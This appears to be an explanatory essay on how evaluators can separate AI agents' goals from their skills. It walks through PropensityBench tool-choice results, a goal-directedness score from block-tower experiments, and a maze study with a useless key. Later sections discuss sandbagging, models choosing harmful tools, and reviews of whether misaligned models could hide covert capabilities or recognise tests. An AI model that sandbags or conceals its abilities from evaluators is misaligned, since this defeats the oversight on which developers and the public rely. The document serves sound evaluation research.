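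### Tools as skill shifters

A tool can remove a skill limit. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) used simulated tools to study whether models would take harmful actions that they couldn't carry out unaided. In each scenario, the model had a task and two tools, and was told that either tool would complete the task. One tool was safe, and the other came with an explicit warning about its harmful consequences.

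OpenAI's o4-mini had a score of 15.8% for choosing harmful tools when the tools' names signalled harm, and 59.3% when the names were innocuous. The tools' functions and the warnings were the same in both cases, so the change was not in the model's skill. A developer who adds a tool called "required_tests" may likewise be telling the agent what to aim for.

Sehwag and colleagues think the choice between the tools directly reflects the model's inclinations, since both tools do the same job. However, the safe tool returned an error whenever the model called it correctly. After that, the model was choosing between causing harm and leaving the task unfinished. A harmful choice then suggests that the model preferred finishing the task to avoiding the harm, which is worrying but different from preferring the harmful method when both work.

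The calculation with the testing tool is sensitive to this kind of side effect. If the tool's presence alone raised the share of runs in which the agent wants tests by up to 10 percentage points, the agent would want them in 40–50% of runs without the tool. Under independence, the estimate of its ability would then widen from 60% to a range of 60–75%. Without independence, the range would widen from 30–80% to 30–90%.

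Another problem is that a tool that makes tests possible also reduces the tokens needed to write them. In some of the 20% of runs that gained tests, the agent may have been able to write them all along but didn't think they were worth the tokens. The developer could check for this by providing the tool on code the agent has already shown it can test. If tests become more common there too, the tool is doing more than making tests possible.

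An imperfect tool causes less trouble. If the tool makes the agent able to write tests in at least 90% of runs, the agent wants tests in between 50% and 60% of runs, and under independence its ability without the tool is between 50% and 60%. Without independence, the upper limit on that ability is still 80%, because the tool added tests in 20% of runs, and the agent must have been unable to write tests in those runs without it.

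### Time, hints and further training

A longer time limit changes an external constraint, but for a slow agent it has the same effect as more skill, because it makes time for tests that used to take too long. It may also affect the goal, since a longer limit suggests that the developer values thoroughness over speed. Time limits were one of six kinds of pressure that Sehwag and colleagues applied, and all six made models more likely to choose harmful tools. The developer could state in both conditions how important tests are, and change only the number of minutes. Hiding the limit would avoid signaling what the developer values, but an agent that doesn't know it has more time can't plan to use it.

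A hint, such as the correct output for a difficult input, is a skill shifter for an agent that can write test code but can't work out what the program should do. The hint also draws the agent's attention to testing. To separate these effects, the developer could remind the agent about tests in some runs without giving it any useful information. If tests appear in 30% of ordinary runs, 40% of runs with the reminder and 50% of runs with the hint, then at most 10 of the hint's 20 added percentage points come from its information, assuming the reminder and the hint affect the agent's goal equally. Alternatively, the developer could put the correct output in the project's documentation without mentioning tests, but the agent might never read it.

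Further training is the hardest to classify, since rewarding an agent for writing tests can change both its goal and its skill. To change only its skill, a developer could train the agent to predict what programs will output, with no reward for tests. To change only its goal, the developer could reward it for writing tests for code it can already test easily. Neither method is certain to work. An agent that gets better at predicting outputs may find tests less effort to write, and one that learns to value tests on easy code may then work out how to write them for harder code.

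The developer can check both kinds of training by measuring goals and skill separately before and after. To measure the goal, the developer can give the agent a finished test file and see whether it keeps or deletes the file, which takes almost no skill. To measure skill, the developer can test the agent on the steps that writing a test requires, as *Measuring a language model's skill and then its use of that skill* describes. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes measuring a general set of propensities, meaning what a system tends to do, alongside its capabilities. A common set would make it easier to notice when training meant to improve one skill has also changed something else, such as the agent's willingness to take risks, but it would miss changes to any goal the set doesn't include.

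## Measuring a language model's skill and then its use of that skill

An observer can measure an agent's skill at each part of a job, calculate how well it could do the whole job with that skill, and then watch how well it actually does. Everitt and colleagues tried this with eight language models that built towers of blocks. Most did worse than their measured skill allowed.

The observer has to know the goal, which here is given in the prompt. The model also has to do its best while the observer measures its skill, which is harder to guarantee.

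### A score relative to the model's own skill

Everitt and colleagues define *goal-directedness* as an agent's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Let c be the agent's level of the capabilities that matter for a task, and let Π_c be the set of all policies with that level, which is the agent's skill-limited set. The *return* R is the total reward that a policy earns on the task. The goal-directedness of an agent with policy π is

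GD = (E[R_π] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀]),

where E stands for the average over many attempts, R_π is the agent's actual return, R₀ is the return from acting at random, and R* is the return of the best policy in Π_c. An agent that makes full use of its skill scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 means that the observer has underestimated the agent's skill.

Suppose an agent has four blocks with heights of 9.5, 8.5, 8.0 and 6.0 cm, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It doesn't know the heights and can only take rough measurements. The tallest possible tower is 18 cm, and two blocks picked at random average 16 cm. Here are two invented agents:

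| | Random average | Best average its skill allows | Actual average | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 16.0 cm | 17.8 cm | 17.2 cm | 0.67 |
| Agent B | 16.0 cm | 17.2 cm | 17.2 cm | 1 |

A and B build equally tall towers, but only B is doing its best. The score is unreliable for an agent with very little skill. If such an agent could average at most 16.1 cm, a lucky extra millimetre would raise its score by a whole point.

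### Estimating the best the model could do

Nobody can list every policy in Π_c, so Everitt and colleagues use the model's results on subtasks to estimate the best return it could get. The pointing experiments followed the same order, first measuring how much people's touches scattered and then calculating the most they could win given that scatter.

For the two-block tower, the subtask is estimating a height. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The prompt explains that measurements are noisy, that repeating them helps, and that there is no limit on their number. In the subtask, the model has to find the height of a single block, and the researchers record how far off its answer is. They then run a simulation:

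1. Take the blocks from one of the model's real attempts at the tower.
2. For each block, draw one of the errors that the model made in the height subtask, and add it to the block's true height.
3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest.
4. Record the true height of a tower made from those two. This is what the model would have achieved by using its skill fully.
5. Record the true height of a tower made from two random blocks.
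6. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the results.

With the four blocks above, suppose the simulation draws errors of −0.3, −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1 cm. The simulated model then estimates the heights as 9.2, 8.1, 8.3 and 6.1 cm, so it picks the first and third blocks and gets a tower of 17.5 cm. A model that is bad at estimating heights often picks the wrong blocks in the simulation too, so picking the wrong blocks in reality doesn't lower its score.

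The simulation is approximate. It draws errors the same way for every block, whatever its height, although measurements of tall blocks are less exact, so it may slightly overestimate a model's ability to tell the tallest ones apart. It also assumes that the model takes equal care over every block, but in one run Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, then measured the two that seemed tallest three more times each. It built the tallest possible tower with only ten measurements.

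### Four tasks and eight models

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower from blocks of unknown height | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing possible divisions, working out their heights, picking the best |
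| Plan and execute | Do the same, then build the towers | The same three, and building |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

There are three ways to divide three blocks into two towers, seven ways to divide four, and 15 ways to divide five. The researchers measured how many divisions a model could produce by repeatedly asking it for another. The simulated model evaluates that many divisions, chosen at random, and estimates the towers' heights with as much error as the real model did. In the tasks that involved building two towers, the environment had a 20% chance of replacing each action with a random one and a 20% chance of adding an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to its reply.

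The researchers tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted every task and subtask from 30 random starting points (seeds), with three, four and five blocks. The researchers excluded attempts that ran too long, usually about 100 steps, which happened mostly with the smaller models. They also tried models trained to reason at length, but these often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, so the results don't cover such models.

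The experiment took place in March and April 2025, and newer models have since replaced all eight that it tested. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with later models. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) examined which goals GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models pick when they can choose for themselves. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept using the first solution they found or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. Because the study was about choosing goals, it doesn't show whether newer models put more of their skill into a goal that someone else has set.

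### What the models left undone

No model clearly made full use of its skill on the information-gathering or combined tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that their shortfall could have been due to chance.

All of the models took significantly fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most took too few to build good towers. A few measurements can sometimes be enough, because a tower builder only needs to know which blocks are tallest. One measurement each will almost certainly put blocks of 10 and 6 cm in the right order. With blocks of 10 and 9 cm, one measurement each gives the wrong order 23% of the time, and ten each reduce this to 1%. In one attempt at the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of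 each, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

The scores measured how fully each model used its building skill in the plan-and-execute task, not how well it performed overall. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built towers as well during it as they did when building was the only task. The GPT-4 models scored lower because they were almost perfect when building was the only task but no better than the other models at the full plan-and-execute task.

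The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues also gave them 15 blocks and a tower that fell at a preset height, to see whether they would rebuild it. Apart from the Gemini models, those that scored higher on the main tasks rebuilt more. These results suggest that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model, but every test took place in the same world of blocks. Everitt and colleagues say establishing this would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

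The researchers tried encouragement as a goal shifter on Gemini 2.0 Flash in the information-gathering task. Telling the model to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made them worse, especially with five blocks. Neither phrase contains advice about blocks, so the improvement is good evidence that the model had unused skill. Even with encouragement, its towers were far below what its measured skill allowed. Either the phrase did little to change the model's goal, or something other than motivation caused the rest of the gap.

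### Other explanations for the gap

A model may do well on each subtask but badly on the whole task because it doesn't see how the parts fit together. The score would then count poor planning as a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. But in the two-tower tasks, they had to add a nudge to the prompt before all the models reliably understood that their first way of dividing the blocks might not be the best.

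Language models also tend to become less accurate in long conversations. To check for this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation, asking for the height of each block and then for the tower. The models generally did better this way than when they got the whole task at once, so length doesn't fully explain the gap. Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, did worse in long conversations on the combined task with four or more blocks. This check can't rule out poor planning, because a model that receives one step at a time doesn't need to plan.

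The method also assumes that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. Everitt and colleagues argue that their results support this, because otherwise the models would have shown full goal-directedness, or long conversations would have explained any shortfall. This argument works only if poor planning didn't cause the shortfall. They accept that a larger task could sometimes motivate a model more, or give it more time to notice and fix its mistakes.

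Even if planning isn't the problem, a model may be pursuing something besides the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to give short answers and finish promptly. When an agent is choosing between the 9 cm and 10 cm blocks, going from one measurement of each to ten of each takes 18 more measurements and adds about 0.22 cm to the chosen block's average height, or 0.012 cm per measurement. An agent that valued each saved measurement at more than 0.012 cm would rather stop after one of each. It would get a low score despite wanting a tall tower and choosing sensibly. The developer could then try making measurement less work, for instance by letting the agent request ten at once, though that wouldn't help an agent that didn't care about height.

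### When the skill test is itself a choice

How well a model does on a subtask also depends on how hard it tries. In one height-estimation run, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged three measurements and was off by 0.20 cm. It could have taken 30, which would have reduced the standard deviation of its average from about 0.55 cm to 0.17 cm. The simulation treats such errors as a limit on the model's skill. Yet Everitt and colleagues also use the number of measurements in this subtask as a second indicator of goal-directedness, so the same test measures both skill and motivation. This second indicator ranks the models much as the main score does.

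Suppose Agent A, which could average 17.8 cm, also takes too few measurements in the height subtask. Its simulated best average might then be 17.4 cm, which would raise its score from 0.67 to 0.86. If Agent A held back as much in the subtask as in the main task, its simulated best average would be 17.2 cm and its score would be 1, making it indistinguishable from Agent B, which has less skill and uses all of it.

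The observer could break the subtask into smaller ones and check whether the model can request a measurement and average a list of numbers. A model that can do both could estimate heights almost perfectly by taking enough measurements, so by this standard the best possible average is nearly 18 cm. But a model might also hold back on these smaller tasks. Breaking tasks down to single tokens would put every program within every model's skill, so the score depends on how far the observer breaks them down.

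Measured skill is still useful as a lower bound on a model's actual skill. If a model estimates heights well in the subtask, a score well below 1 is evidence of unused skill, provided that the model can also combine the steps. A score of 1 is weaker evidence of full effort, since the model may have held back in both the subtask and the full task.

An evaluation can also fail to find a model's upper limit because it has too few hard tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. METR couldn't set an upper bound on the model's capabilities from the results and concluded that doing so would require more hard tasks. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several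 weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

Harder tasks don't solve the problem if a model fails them on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A developer can make this less likely by training the model on the task and rewarding success. The training may also teach the model a new skill, but that matters less for an upper bound on its original skill. If the model still fails after thorough training, it probably couldn't have succeeded before, unless it also held back during training.

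### Moves towards a useless key

Another way to look for a competing goal is to examine the direction of an agent's mistakes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, a text map of a grid with walls. The model had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open spaces to mazes.

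A move was correct if it was on a shortest path to the goal. In the runs used to study the model's internals, 97.3% of moves were correct on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Every move was correct on grids without walls, compared with 66.6% in mazes. We would expect this pattern if limited skill caused the mistakes.

The researchers also mirrored the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along a diagonal, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. They conclude that the model responds to the features that matter for the task, not to incidental details of the layout. The strength of this evidence depends on how the original grids were laid out. If the goal was usually at the bottom right, a habit of moving down and to the right would have hurt the model's performance on the rotated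 grids. If starts and goals were placed at random, the habit would do equal harm before and after rotation, so comparing the averages couldn't reveal it.

Another set of grids included a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. However, 97.2% of all moves were optimal, and the model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs.

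In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. With about 100 pairs of runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Whether mistakes with a direction indicate a goal

The 75% figure suggests that the key attracted the model, but that figure needs a baseline. Suppose the goal is above and to the right of the model, and the key is below and to the left. With no walls in the way, moving up or right is correct, so any wrong move goes towards the key, whether or not the key attracts the model. An observer could measure the key's effect by removing it and counting how many wrong moves still go towards the square where it was. The 67.3% figure needs a similar comparison, because the model may have favoured that path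 for some other reason.

If the attraction is real, it could have several causes. The researchers conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The model might also have misunderstood the task. The prompt explains what keys and doors do, so a model that didn't notice there was no door might fetch the key to reach the goal. Its mistakes would then lean toward the key even though it was pursuing the assigned goal.

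An experimenter could test the second explanation by stating in the prompt that there is no door. If the detours stopped, the model had probably misunderstood. If they continued, the experimenter could place the key at different distances from the shortest path. A model that valued the key might go one step out of its way for it but not ten, and the longest detour it made would indicate how much it valued the key. Replacing the key with an equally useless stone would show whether the model was drawn to keys or to any object on the map.

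The model's internal activity provides some evidence that it often represented the map incorrectly. The researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the map from this activity, then checked the model's moves against the reconstruction. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The researchers attribute a substantial share of the failures to inaccurate or blurry representations of the grid. But a wrong move will sometimes be right on another map by chance, especially in open grids, where two of the four directions may be correct. In full mazes, where most of the mistakes occurred, only 37.4% of the wrong moves were right on the reconstruction. The moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one overall, so the reconstruction isn't an exact record of what the model was acting on.

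It is reasonable to call the attraction to keys a goal if it predicts what the model will do on new maps, including how far it will go for a key. The model doesn't need to have a deliberate plan. It matters whether key collecting is a goal or an ordinary error because the two should change differently as models improve. A more skilled model should make fewer mistakes from misreading mazes. If it is also attracted to keys, it may collect them more often, because it can find a route to the key and still reach the maze's goal in time.

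### When low risk depends on low skill

The same problem arises with much higher stakes when a developer assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate claims about skill and goals. It claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the skills they would need to do harm unnoticed. It also claims that severe and pervasive *misalignment* (goals that conflict with what the developer intended) is very unlikely to have escaped detection. The limitations it lists include that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

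Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

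A model that lacks the skill to do harm will have a harmless record whatever its goals. Its scores on tests of dangerous skills may also depend on its goals, because a model that wanted to cause harm might have a reason to do badly on them. To hide its skill, it would have to do badly consistently, including on tests it didn't recognise as tests.

An assessment that relies on a model's limited skill also has to be repeated as models improve, even if their goals stay the same. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research and development.
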